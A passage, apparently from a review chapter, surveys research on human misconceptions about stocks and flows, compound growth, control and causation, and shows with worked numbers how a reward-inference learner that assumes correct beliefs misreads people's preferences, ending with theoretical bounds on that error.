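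Trouble reading graphs does not seem to explain the students' mistakes. To test this, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation*, gave 173 graduate students a graph of people entering and leaving a department store each minute for half an hour. All of the students had taken calculus. Almost all could find the minute when the most people entered (96%) and the minute when the most left (95%), but only 44% could say when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest. Finding when the store was fullest takes no arithmetic, because that happens where the two lines cross and people start leaving faster than they arrive. Yet 29% chose the minute when arrivals exceeded departures by the most.

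Cronin and colleagues then tried to make the problem easier, using several groups of students.

| Change to the task | Found the fullest minute without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes of data instead of 30 | 44% | 52% |
| Bars instead of lines | 52% | 69% |
| Numbers or text instead of a graph | 61% | 51% |
| A bathtub instead of a store | 22% | 23% |
| Leaving early for correct answers, instead of staying up to an hour | 19% | 16% |
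| A simple practice problem first | 8% | 27% |

None of these differences was statistically significant by the usual standard, although those for the bars and the practice problem came close. Some groups were small, so modest benefits could have gone unnoticed. In the practice problem, ten people entered an empty store each minute and five left, and students had to write down how many were inside after each of five minutes. Half of them got it wrong, most by writing 5, 5, 5, 5, 5. The students who could leave early were also told which of their answers were wrong and could try again as often as they liked. After six attempts, 81% of them had found the minute with the most people inside, and the rest never found it.

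In a last experiment, 282 students drew the number of people in the store. Nearly half drew the wrong pattern, and 71% of the wrong drawings had the same shape as the inflow or as the difference between the two flows. Cronin and colleagues call this the *correlation heuristic*. An engineer could write one version of it as a set of believed dynamics,

$$\hat S(t) = a + b\,\big[I(t) - O(t)\big]$$

in which the stock itself, rather than its rate of change, follows the net flow. A person who believes this expects the bath to start emptying as soon as someone begins to close the tap.

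Training helps somewhat. Sterman (2010) found that about 25% of students still drew the wrong pattern after half a semester of a course on stocks and flows, compared with 46% of the students Cronin and colleagues tested.

### Is it the question?

Some researchers attribute much of the failure to how the problem is presented. Hämäläinen, Luoma and Saarinen, in *On the importance of behavioral operational research*, revisited the accumulation studies and got opposite results depending on the wording and the graphs. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task design* reports an experiment with 277 people aged 18 to 75, in which about 80% answered correctly when the problem was purely verbal. In *Does Modification of Representation Format Affect Stock–Flow Thinking*, people did better with pictures that showed each flow as an amount per unit of time.

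Presenting the problem in words does not always help. Fewer than half of the students who read the department store figures as text found the minute when the store was fullest, though the text made them work through twelve pairs of numbers. The data from Cronin and colleagues also give the critics some support. Among students who answered incorrectly from a line graph, 44% chose the peak of the net inflow. Among those who answered incorrectly from a table, only 3% did, and most said the answer could not be determined. The table didn't make students much more accurate, but it removed most of the systematic error, which is the part that counts as a misconception. Like beliefs about falling objects, beliefs about stocks seem to depend on how the problem is presented.

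Someone who judges a system from charts of its flows is therefore especially likely to mislead a learner. Suppose a reservoir is close to overflowing and gains 10 units of water a day. One plan costs nothing and cuts the gain to 5 units a day. Another uses expensive pumps to make the reservoir lose 5 units a day. A person using the correlation heuristic expects the level to drop under either plan, and chooses the free one. A learner that assumes the person's beliefs are correct must conclude that the person would rather risk a flood than pay for pumps.

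Much the same misreading is possible with climate policy. In *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007) gave MIT graduate students a short summary of climate science and asked them to sketch the emissions that would let atmospheric carbon dioxide level off. At the time, people were emitting greenhouse gases about twice as fast as natural processes removed them, so concentrations would keep rising until emissions fell to the rate of removal. But 84% of the students drew sketches inconsistent with this, and most thought concentrations could level off while emissions stayed above removal.

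Someone with that belief may support small cuts in emissions and expect them to be enough. An economist who assumes that voters understand the atmosphere would conclude that this person doesn't care about people living in 2100. Sterman and Booth Sweeney suggest that low public support for cutting emissions may come from such misconceptions rather than a strong preference for the present. This is plausible but unproven, because they tested students' understanding and didn't study how people vote.

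### Orders that have not arrived

Delays make stocks harder to manage. Booth Sweeney and Sterman also described a factory that needs four weeks to change its output, and whose weekly orders jump from 10,000 to 11,000 units. By the time output changes, the factory's inventory has fallen by 4,000 units. To replace them, it has to produce more than 11,000 units a week for a while. Only 44% of students drew production rising above orders, and in 89% of the drawings the extra production did not match the units lost.

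The best-known experiment on delay is a board game about beer. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) analysed how people play it. Each team has a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each player orders beer from the next one up the chain. An order takes about two weeks to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. Each week, a player pays 50 cents for every case in storage and a dollar for every case they owe but cannot deliver. Players cannot talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers order. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

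That one change causes months of shortages followed by a glut for most teams. In the 11 games that Sterman analysed, teams spent $2,028 on average. They would have spent $204 if they had followed a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings.

Sterman fitted the same kind of rule to each player. In slightly different symbols, the number of cases ordered in week $t$ is

$$O_t = \max\!\big(0,\ \hat L_t + k\,[\,G - S_t - w P_t\,]\big)$$

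$\hat L_t$ is the demand the player expects, $S_t$ is the stock on hand minus any unfilled orders, and $P_t$ is the *supply line*, the beer the player has ordered but not yet received. $G$ is the player's target. The weight $k$ is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to make up each week, and $w$ is the fraction of the supply line the player takes into account. A player with $w = 1$ counts a case on order the same as a case in the storeroom, while a player with $w = 0$ ignores cases on order.

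The best settings had $k$ and $w$ both equal to 1. The average player had a $k$ of 0.26 and a $w$ of 0.34, so two out of three cases of beer already on the way had no effect on the next order. A player who is short of beer therefore orders more this week, sees no improvement, and orders again next week to cover the same shortage. All of it arrives about a month later. Afterwards, many players blamed the customers, guessing that demand had swung up and down when it had changed only once.

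A learner that assumes players count the whole supply line will misread these orders in a way that is easy to calculate. It sees an order, sets $w$ to 1 and solves for the target. The answer is

$$G_{\text{inferred}} = G + (1 - w)\,P_t$$

With Sterman's average values, a target of 17 and a $w$ of 0.34, a player waiting for 30 cases appears to have a target of 37. The learner would conclude that the player is very averse to running out, and an automated ordering system built on that estimate would overstock the warehouse. One clue to the error is that the apparent target rises and falls with the amount of beer in transit, whereas a real preference for a large reserve would stay the same.

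But people may also over-order for reasons other than misunderstanding delay. In Dogan and Sterman's games, customers always bought four cases a week and everyone knew this beforehand, yet orders still swung up and down. The fitted rule again suggested that players typically did not understand the delays. Croson, Donohue and colleagues (2014) also found swings under known, constant demand, but attributed them partly to players' doubts about what their partners would do. Giving players extra stock to cushion against one another's mistakes made their orders steadier. A player who over-orders because of such doubts understands delay, so a learner that attributed the orders to a misconception would be wrong.

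Fu and Gonzalez found that players improved significantly when they repeated the game, although earlier studies had suggested that people learn little in such settings. A system that learns from demonstrations should therefore not assume that an experienced buyer makes a beginner's mistakes.

### Growth that feeds on itself

When a quantity grows by a fixed percentage, each increase is larger than the last. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, showed people series such as a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to predict the value five years later. If the pattern continues, the index reaches about 22,000. In some conditions, two thirds of people gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved the guesses.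 The tendency to underestimate exponential growth is called *exponential growth bias*.

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, looked for exponential growth bias in American surveys from 1977 and 1983. Interviewers had asked people to imagine buying $1,000 worth of furniture in twelve monthly instalments, then to say how much they would expect to pay in total and what interest rate that would be. A total of $1,200 means a true annual rate of about 35%, not the tempting 20%, because the buyer repays some of the loan every month and so owes only about half of it on average over the year. Nearly everyone guessed too low. Stango and Zinman showed that the same bias would also make people underestimate how fast savings grow. Households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after adjustments for income, education and many other differences.

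Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, describe the bias with a single number, $\alpha$. Someone who leaves money at interest rate $i$ for $T$ years expects each dollar to become

$$(1 + \alpha i)^T + (1 - \alpha)\, i\, T$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is the correct compound-interest formula. At $\alpha = 0$ the person expects the same dollar amount of interest every year, with no interest on earlier interest. In a representative sample of the United States, where people were paid for accurate answers, about a third were at or near $\alpha = 0$. More biased people had accumulated less wealth. Levy and Tasoff also showed people a simple graph, but it did not reduce the bias.

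Other remedies have worked better. Schonger and Sele (2020) asked people how many infections a set of public-health measures would prevent. Most people drastically underestimated the number, but they did better when they were given the epidemic's doubling time rather than its daily growth rate. When people were asked how much time the measures would gain, the typical answer was correct.

Song (2020) tested whether a better understanding of growth changes what people do. In a field experiment in rural China, explaining compound interest to households raised their pension contributions by roughly 40%. This increase is hard to account for if the households had been saving little only because they preferred to spend. The explanation had a larger effect on people who had underestimated compound interest than on those who had overestimated it, as one would expect if it worked by correcting their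 beliefs, though it may also have worked partly by encouraging them to save.

Real impatience can also reduce saving. Goda, Levy and colleagues (2019) measured both growth bias (underestimating compound growth) and a tendency to favour the present in a national sample, and found that each predicted retirement savings separately. A learner cannot infer from an account balance alone how much of a shortfall comes from each.

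### Patience misread, with numbers

Imagine a saver who discounts future money by 4.7% a year, so that $1,000 today is worth as much to them as $4,000 in thirty years. A bank offers an account that pays 7% a year, in which $1,000 would grow to $7,612 in thirty years. The saver should take it. But the saver has an $\alpha$ of 0, so they count thirty interest payments of $70 and expect only $3,100. That is less than $4,000, so they spend the money.

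A learner that assumes correct beliefs has now seen someone turn down $7,612, and concludes that the saver discounts the future by more than 7% a year. Suppose the bank keeps raising its rate. At 10%, the saver expects thirty payments of $100, for a total of $4,000, and is willing to open the account. The account would actually grow to $17,449, and the learner assumes the saver knows this, so it puts the saver's discount rate at 10%, more than twice the true figure. In the notation of the value equation, the saver's $\gamma$ is 0.955 a year and the learner's estimate is 0.909. The saver values a dollar thirty years away at 25 cents, but the learner thinks the figure is about 6 cents.

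The size of the mistake depends on how long the money stays in the bank:

| Years in the account | Amount the saver wants for $1,000 | Interest rate at which the saver accepts, and the learner's estimate | True discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1,260 | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| 10 | $1,587 | 5.9% | 4.7% |
| 20 | $2,520 | 7.6% | 4.7% |
| 30 | $4,000 | 10.0% | 4.7% |

Over five years, the learner's estimate of the saver's discount rate is nearly right. If the learner uses those five-year choices to predict what the saver will do about a pension, its prediction will be wrong, and it may conclude that the saver cares especially little about old age. Experiments on time preference more often find that people discount less per year as the delay gets longer, so an estimated discount rate that rises with the horizon is a reason to suspect that the person is miscalculating growth.

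In this example, offering the saver a guaranteed $6,000 in thirty years for $1,000 today would settle the matter. The saver would have no interest to calculate and would accept, since $6,000 is more than $4,000. The learner would predict a refusal, because it has inferred that the saver wants $17,449.

Many reward-inference methods fix $\gamma$ in advance instead of estimating it, so the error ends up in the inferred reward function. If $\gamma$ is fixed at a value that implies a patient saver, the method can account for low savings only by inferring that the saver expects to get little out of money later in life.

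### Miles per gallon

People can also mistake a curve for a straight line when nothing grows over time. American car makers state fuel economy in miles per gallon, and buyers tend to assume that equal gains in this number save equal amounts of fuel. Larrick and Soll (2008) named this the *MPG illusion*. They described a town with 100 cars that get 15 miles per gallon and 100 that get 34, each driven 10,000 miles a year. The town can replace the first group with cars that get 19 miles per gallon, or the second with cars that get 44.

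The second option looks better, with a gain of 10 miles per gallon against 4. But fuel use is distance divided by miles per gallon:

$$\frac{10{,}000}{15} - \frac{10{,}000}{19} \approx 140 \text{ gallons}, \qquad \frac{10{,}000}{34} - \frac{10{,}000}{44} \approx 67 \text{ gallons}$$

Larrick and Soll asked people whether to replace less efficient or more efficient cars to save fuel. Replacing the less efficient cars would save more than twice as much. Only 25% of people shown miles per gallon chose that option, compared with 64% of people shown the same facts as gallons per 100 miles.

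If a learner watches a town official choose the 44-mile-per-gallon cars and assumes that the official has done this calculation, it will conclude that the official knowingly gave up a saving of about 7,350 gallons of fuel a year, worth $22,000 at $3 a gallon. It might attribute this to a taste for the newer model or indifference to the town's budget. If the learner also saw the official choose differently when given figures in gallons per 100 miles, a mistake about the fuel savings would be a much better explanation. The cars and the fuel are the same in both cases, so a preference about either should lead to the same choice.

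## False beliefs about cause, chance and control

Savers who misjudge compound interest are wrong about the size of a real effect, but people can also believe that an action has an effect when it has none. They then perform a useless step, and a learner that assumes they know it is useless has to explain the step some other way.

### Control over chance

*The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) introduced that term for an expectation of personal success that is higher than the real odds justify. *Langer’s Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes her best-known experiment, in which office workers paid a dollar for a lottery ticket, a card with a picture of a football player. Some chose their card and others were handed one. Before the draw, Langer offered to buy the tickets back. The 27 people who had chosen their card asked for $8.67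 on average, and the 26 who had been handed one asked for $1.96. In another experiment, people learned their ticket's three numbers either over several days or all at once, and could then swap it for a ticket in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who had learned the numbers gradually, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

If beliefs about the odds fully explained the prices, the choosers must have rated their chances more than four times as high. But Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that people may have picked a player they liked, or expected to feel terrible if they sold a ticket that then won. Neither reason is a false belief, so in those cases a learner would be right to attribute the price to fondness for the ticket rather than to a misconception.

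Klusowski and colleagues then ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants to test whether choosing makes people feel luckier. In the first seven, people either chose or were given numbers or colours in a lottery, and the choosers were no more confident of winning and bet no more money than the others. In later experiments, the researchers hid a prize in one of several identical boxes, and a minority of choosers rated their own box as the most likely to win. These people already believed the boxes differed before they chose, so choosing did not create the belief. If someone always takes the middle box because they think it is more likely to win, a learner that assumes correct beliefs will infer that they prefer things in the middle.

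Attempts to replicate findings about other influences on the illusion of control have had mixed results. Langer and Roth (1975) found that people who win early in a run of chance events feel more in control of it. The entry *Heads I win, tails it's chance* in FORRT's replication database lists a successful replication from 2022, with a smaller effect than expected. Chodzyńska and Polak (2020), in *Information about objective probability of a lottery and the illusion of control*, could not reproduce Langer's finding that familiar symbols increase the illusion. In the same study, telling people the exact odds of winning weakened the illusion but did not remove it. So telling a demonstrator the true dynamics may not be enough to correct their beliefs about them.

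Some slot machines have a "stopper" button that brakes the reels. Pressing it is a useless step, because the machine has already determined the result when the reels start to spin. Yet Clark and Wohl note that many gamblers who press it and win feel strongly that they caused the win. They also suggest that most people who are late for a meeting would press a lift's "door close" button repeatedly even if they knew it was disconnected. The lift example is a thought experiment, not a finding, but it illustrates why pressing a useless button doesn't prove that someone believes it works.

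A useless control can also do some good. Clark and Wohl describe a study in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can bring on intense anxiety. Patients who thought they could lower the carbon dioxide with a dial panicked less, although the dial did nothing. A learner that inferred that these patients valued having the dial would be roughly right, and an assistant that removed it as pointless would make them worse off.

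### Too little credit for real control

People with no control over a result cannot underestimate their control, so experiments with lotteries cannot detect underestimation. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, varied how much control people had and found that those with a great deal of control underestimated it. Collins, in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, summarises one experiment in which people clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen. People overestimated their control when clicking worked 0% or 15% of the time, underestimated it when clicking worked 85% of the time, and judged it correctly when clicking always worked.

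Moore, one of the co-authors, cannot vouch for the data. He states on Many Co-Authors, a website that records where the data in Gino's joint papers came from, that Gino handled all the data files and that he never had access to the raw data. But he also reports a new, preregistered repeat of the second study, and its results largely match the original.

The pattern may reflect uncertainty more than a general faith in one's own powers. People who are unsure how much control they have tend to give answers nearer the middle of the scale, which are too high when control is low and too low when it is high. For a learner, though, the errors are systematic either way. Suppose that a button produces some result with probability $p$, that the person believes the probability is $\hat p$, and that the result is worth $V$ to them. The person will press the button as long as the effort costs less than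 $\hat p V$. A learner that sees where they stop, and assumes they know $p$, infers

$$V_{\text{inferred}} = \frac{\hat p}{p}\,V$$

If the button works 85% of the time and the person thinks it works 60% of the time, the learner underestimates how much the result matters to them by 29%. If it works 15% of the time and they think it works 30% of the time, the learner infers that the result matters twice as much as it does. The same person can therefore seem to care much more about the result at one control panel than at another. If the button never works, $p$ is zero and no value of the result can explain why anyone presses it, so the learner has to conclude that the person likes pressing the button.

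### Remedies that do nothing

A person usually has to work out from experience whether an action has an effect. Suppose 100 people catch a cold, 80 of them take a herbal remedy, and some of the 100 recover within a week:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the herb | 64 ($a$) | 16 ($b$) |
| Did not take it | 16 ($c$) | 4 ($d$) |

*Contingency* measures how much the outcome depends on the supposed cause. It is the rate of the outcome with the cause minus the rate without it:

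$$\Delta P = \frac{a}{a+b} - \frac{c}{c+d} = \frac{64}{80} - \frac{16}{20} = 0$$

The herb makes no difference, because 80% of people recover with or without it. But 64 people took it and recovered, far more than in any other cell of the table, and they would understandably recommend it.

Psychologists call the false belief that one event causes another an *illusion of causality*, or illusory causation. *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) compares it to an optical illusion, because anyone can experience it under the right conditions, and links it to superstition and pseudoscience. *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions* treats the illusion of control as an illusion of causality in which the supposed cause is the person's own action.

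In a typical experiment, people see whether each of a series of patients took a treatment and whether each recovered, and then judge how well the treatment works. The researchers set the contingency to zero, so recovery is equally likely with or without the treatment. Frequent recovery and frequent use of the treatment both strengthen the illusion that it works, because they produce more coincidences in which a patient takes it and recovers. If 80 people take the treatment and the recovery rate is 80%, 64 of them recover, compared with four if 20 people take it and the rate is 20%. The contingency is zero in both cases. *Causal Illusions in the Service of Political Attitudes* reports that people who see many such coincidences systematically overestimate the link. *Causal illusions in children when the outcome is frequent* gives the example of a football fan who always watches from the same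 armchair for luck. If the team is good, it will usually win while the fan is sitting there.

One explanation is that people rely on memory. Each time a patient recovers after treatment, the association between the two grows stronger, and people take its strength as evidence without asking how untreated patients do. This would explain why teaching people to make that comparison seems to help. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* reports a partial benefit from teaching, and Clark and Wohl cite work in which instructions to think analytically reduced the illusion of control. Better knowledge may not change behaviour, however. Clark and Wohl also describe an undergraduate statistics course that included the mathematics of gambling, in which students did better on the final test but did not gamble any less.

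Someone who always acts has a harder problem than someone who remembers comparisons poorly, because they have no comparisons to remember. If all 100 people take the herb, then $c$ and $d$ are both zero, and the second fraction in the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Eighty recoveries out of 100 could mean that the herb cured everyone who recovered, that it did nothing, or that it kept the other 20 people ill when they would otherwise have recovered. No analysis of these records alone could tell which is true. People who think a step is necessary also have a good reason never to leave it out, so they are unlikely to collect the evidence that could correct them.

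### A useless step, with numbers

In an invented example, a worker showing a robot how to run a label printer taps the side of the machine before pressing start. The printer starts 90% of the time whether or not anyone taps it, but the worker believes that without the tap it would start only 60% of the time. A successful start is worth 10 points, and each tap subtracts 1 point for effort. The worker therefore expects the tap to add 3 points through more reliable starts, for a net gain of 2. With $\beta = 1.5$, the choice rule makes the worker tap about 95% of the time.

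A learner that knows how the printer works, and assumes that the worker does too, should expect a tap only 18% of the time. It cannot put the difference down to carelessness, because a person who chose completely at random would still tap only half the time. It can account for the taps if the worker gets a reward from tapping itself, and the size of that reward is

$$r_{\text{tap}} = \big(\widehat{\Delta P} - \Delta P\big)\,V = (0.3 - 0)\times 10 = 3$$

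where $\widehat{\Delta P}$ is the contingency the worker believes in. The learner now has a reward function that pays 3 points for every tap. A robot that maximises it would have reason to keep tapping indefinitely, since each tap brings a net gain of 2 points, whereas the worker only ever wanted labels.

Changing the stakes would reveal the mistake. If a test page is worth only 2 points, the worker expects a tap to gain 0.6 points, which is less than the tap deducts, and so taps only about 35% of the time. The learner, which has inferred that the worker enjoys tapping, still predicts a rate of 95%.

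Another learner might start with no knowledge of the printer and try to work out its dynamics from the demonstrations. Like the worker, it would have almost no examples of what happens without a tap, and one or two would not be enough. If the worker forgets to tap once and the printer starts anyway, the odds that the tap is useless rise by a factor of only 1.5. Ten attempts without a tap, nine of them successful, would raise those odds from even to nearly 10 to 1. The worker could run this test in a few minutes but believes the tap matters, and so expects each attempt to lose 2 points. A system trained by imitation would have a related problem, because it would copy the tap without any theory of what the tap is for.

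### Two possible causes

The printer example has one supposed cause and one effect, but most faults and illnesses have several possible causes, and people must combine evidence to judge between them. In *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, Rottman and Hastie (2015) studied two habits they had identified in an earlier review of causal reasoning.

People adjust their beliefs too little when they learn whether an alternative cause is present. Flu and asthma, for example, can both cause a cough. Flu becomes less likely if a coughing patient turns out to have asthma, because the asthma is enough to account for the cough, and more likely if the patient does not have asthma. Statisticians call this adjustment *explaining away*.

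Rottman and Hastie taught 51 students about invented links between body chemicals. In one set of links, either of two causes could produce an effect, which never occurred without at least one of them. Students saw a diagram and then 32 cases, one at a time, that contained everything they needed to answer correctly. They earned 8 cents for each correct answer.

| What the students knew | Correct chance that the first cause was present | Average answer |
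|---|---|---|
| Effect and second cause both present | 60% | 70% |
| Effect present, second cause unknown | 71% | 59% |
| Effect present, second cause absent | 100% | 69% |

The correct answer falls as evidence for the second cause grows, but the students' answers did not fall. The last row is the most surprising, because the second cause had been ruled out and the first was the only explanation left. Students did better when the causes were quantities on a scale from 0 to 100. Each extra point on one cause should then have lowered their estimate of the other by 0.8 points, but the median student lowered it by 0.44.

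Suppose a technician with the beliefs in the table looks after a pump whose warning light can come on because of a leak or a faulty sensor. Each time the light comes on, the technician decides whether to stop the pump and search for a leak. Searching makes sense if the chance of a leak times the damage it would do is greater than the cost of stopping. When the sensor is known to be faulty, the technician puts the chance of a leak at 70% instead of the correct 60%, so a learner that assumes correct beliefs will overestimate how much leaks matter to the technician by about 17%. When the sensor is working, the technician puts the chance at 69% instead of 100%, and the learner will underestimate how much leaks matter by 31%. A leak does the same damage in both cases, so the change in the learner's estimate points to a false belief, as the players' apparent targets do in the beer game.

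### Information that should not matter

The other habit is using evidence that no longer improves a prediction. If a boiler heats a pipe and the pipe heats a radiator, knowing whether the boiler is on helps predict whether the radiator is warm. But once someone has felt that the pipe is hot, knowing about the boiler doesn't help any further. The general rule is called the *Markov condition*. Once the state of the middle link in a causal chain is known, the two ends carry no further information about each other. The same is true of two effects of one cause once the state of the cause is known.

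In Rottman and Hastie's chain, the correct answer was 75% regardless of the far end's state. Students' answers averaged 78% when the far end agreed with the middle and 59% when it did not. Across all the relevant questions, 44 of the 51 students showed the same tendency, so the result was not due to a few confused people.

A homeowner with this habit might feel the hot pipe and then walk to the cellar to check the boiler before deciding whether to bleed the radiator. The trip is another useless step, though it is meant to gather information rather than change anything. A learner that knows the trip cannot improve the decision will infer that the homeowner cares about the boiler for its own sake. If the boiler is off, the homeowner may decide differently, and the learner will take this as further evidence that the boiler matters to the homeowner.

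An engineer could not correct for this habit with one fixed adjustment. Rehder (2025), in *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning*, notes that more than a dozen studies have found it, but that its direction reverses when some causes promote their effects and others prevent them. Rehder also tested students on a four-part network in which one cause affected a final outcome by two routes. When every cause promoted its effect, irrelevant information shifted the students' answers by 9.6 points on a 100-point scale. When one link prevented its effect instead, so that the two routes worked against each other, the shift was 2.5 points and was not statistically significant.

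Rehder's explanation is that people imagine a small number of possible states of the system, perhaps a dozen or so, starting with the most typical-looking ones. If every link promotes the next, the typical states have everything present or everything absent. People search only briefly from there, so they see the parts as more closely tied together than they are. When the two routes conflict, no state looks typical, so the starting point doesn't bias the search. On this account, the habit comes from thinking quickly, and a demonstrator with more time might make fewer such errors.

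### When the answers are reasonable

These calculations assume that the diagram is complete, which a person could reasonably doubt. Perhaps the boiler also warms the radiator's room through the floor, or an unmentioned thermostat controls both the boiler and a second pipe. In either case, the boiler would still be informative after someone had felt the pipe. Rottman and Hastie acknowledge that a purely verbal description may leave room for such doubts. They told their own students to assume that nothing else mattered and showed them data that fitted the diagram, so doubt about the diagram is a weaker explanation of those students' answers. However, the data covered only 32 cases, and the students may not have fully believed the instructions.

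Marchant, Quillien and Chaigneau (2023), in *Uncertainty can explain apparent mistakes in causal reasoning*, worked out how a person with such doubts should answer. In their model, the person thinks the diagram is right with some probability and otherwise assumes that the variables are unrelated. A probability of 59% best fitted one set of published answers. With that single number, the model's typical error was less than half that of the standard calculation, and the model fitted 40 of 43 participants better. It also accounted for a third known error, in which people's answers are too close to 50%.

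If a person doubts the diagram, evidence that would otherwise be irrelevant becomes relevant because it bears on whether the diagram is right. A hot pipe and a cold boiler are a surprising combination if boilers heat pipes, and less surprising if the two are unrelated. A person who finds this combination should therefore trust the diagram less and move their estimate for the radiator towards 50%. With Rottman and Hastie's chain and a 59% trust in the diagram, the right answers become 67% when the far end agrees with the middle and 60% when it does not. The students' answers differed by 19 points rather than 7, so such doubt would explain their low answer well but not the whole difference.

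The same calculation for the two-cause problem gives 56%, 62% and 71%, in the order of the table. The students said 70%, 59% and 69%. Their strangest answer was that a cause was only 69% likely when it was the sole remaining explanation, but that is close to the 71% a reasonable doubter would give. Doubt cannot explain why they thought one cause was 70% likely when they already knew the other was present, since a doubter would say 56%.

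The technician needs a different remedy under each explanation. A technician who doubts the wiring diagram should search differently after seeing it confirmed a few hundred times, but one who fails to discount alternative causes may keep looking for leaks behind a sensor that everyone knows is broken.

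## How much a false belief can distort an inferred reward

A learner that assumed people's beliefs were correct doubled the thirty-year saver's discount rate and credited the printer worker with 3 imaginary points per tap. Those figures depend on the details of each example, so theorists have asked more generally whether a slightly wrong model of a person leads to only a slightly wrong reward function. A group mainly at Berkeley argues that the error in the reward usually stays in proportion to the error in the model, while a group at Oxford proves that any error about the dynamics, however small, removes the guarantee of a useful answer. Despite the apparent conflict, both sets of theorems can hold because they allow different rewards and measure error differently.

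### A tiny error with a huge effect

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure how far a person's behaviour departs from the learner's model with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a\mid s)}\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the person's policy, and $\tilde\pi$ is the policy the learner's model predicts for someone with the same reward function. $D$ is zero if the two match, and it grows when the person often takes actions to which the model assigns low probability. In the thermostat example, a valve theorist who wants 20 degrees sets the dial to 28 about 20 times in 21, while the model predicts 1 time in 21, so $D$ is 2.7.

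Their first theorem shows that if actions vary continuously, then for any set of demonstrations and any limit on $D$, there is a possible person who stays within the limit but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error is more than half the largest error possible.

Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. The unknown reward parameter, $\theta$, is near 0 for someone who likes low numbers and near 1 for someone who likes high ones. This person likes low numbers but greatly overrates a tiny range of numbers right next to 1. If the only demonstration is the number 1, the learner infers a $\theta$ near 1, although the true value is near 0. The range can be so narrow that the overrating hardly ever affects a choice, which keeps $D$ tiny.

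Hong and colleagues consider this case contrived because the quirk has to affect exactly the action that was demonstrated, and a person who had it would rarely produce that demonstration. Misconceptions also tend to affect behavior more broadly. The valve theory, for example, affects what someone does every cold evening, not just at one precise dial position.

### When the error stays in proportion

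Their second theorem is more hopeful. If the person's policy and the learner's model are both *strongly log-concave*, then on average

$$\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true reward parameter, $\tilde\theta$ is the learner's estimate and $c$ is a positive number that depends on the problem.

Strong log-concavity means that a plot of an action's log-probability against the possible values of the unknown reward is a single dome that curves downwards everywhere by at least $c$. With plentiful data, the learner picks the reward at the top of the dome obtained by averaging over all the demonstrations. No model can, on average, make the person's actions more probable than the person's own policy does, so the top is at most $D$ higher than the point for the true reward. Because the dome curves so sharply, the true reward must be close to the inferred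 one if $D$ is small.

In everyday terms, raising a reward must not make someone stop preferring an action and then prefer it again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But Hong and colleagues also found a simple task that breaks this rule. In a grid of nine squares, going up from the centre is worth $\theta$ or $10-\theta$, whichever is larger. Going up is the best move only when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6. Two separate ranges of $\theta$ therefore explain why someone would go up, and a learner that sees the move could easily pick the wrong one.

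For false beliefs about dynamics, Hong and colleagues add a limit on $D$ itself:

$$D \;\le\; \frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For each action, we sum the differences between the believed probability of each next state and the probability the learner assumes. $\Delta_P$ is the largest of these sums.

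With 4 actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount of 0.9, the factor in front of $\Delta_P$ is 800. Suppose a person thinks an action works 90% of the time when it works 85% of the time. The probabilities of the two outcomes are each off by 0.05, so $\Delta_P$ is 0.1 and the limit on $D$ is 80. But $D$ could not exceed about 21 whatever the person believed, because total future rewards differ by at most 20, which limits how rarely a noisily rational person takes any action. The limit is therefore informative only if the belief is within about 1.3 percentage points of the truth. For the gridworld in Hong and colleagues' experiments, with 5 actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount of 0.98, the factor is 75,000. The result proves that the damage shrinks to zero as the belief approaches the truth, but it gives no useful estimate of the damage from any realistic misconception.

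### Simulated demonstrators and ten people

The experiments are more informative about typical cases. In the gridworld, simulated demonstrators crossed an 8-by-4 grid towards a goal worth 3, past lava squares that would trap them. They could also stop at a nearer square worth 1. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time, but the demonstrators believed this happened less often, a version of the illusion of control. They therefore favoured the distant goal more strongly than an informed demonstrator would. The learner knew everything except the value of the goal.

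The error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the demonstrators' belief became less accurate on all three boards that Hong and colleagues tried. On one board the error rose faster than on the others, and so did $D$. The size of a false belief's effect on behaviour predicted the reward error better than the size of the mistake itself. Kempton's homeowners fit this pattern, since their mistake about heat loss made no measurable difference.

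The set-up also limited how much the learner could overestimate the goal's value. Overconfident demonstrators make the goal look more valuable than it is, but the learner considered only values from 1 to 4. The true value was 3, so it could overestimate by at most 1.

Hong and colleagues then used Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game in which Reddy and colleagues had earlier inferred players' false beliefs. The unknown reward was the position of the landing pad. Simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the lander sideways, and the error in the inferred reward again grew gradually as their misjudgment increased.

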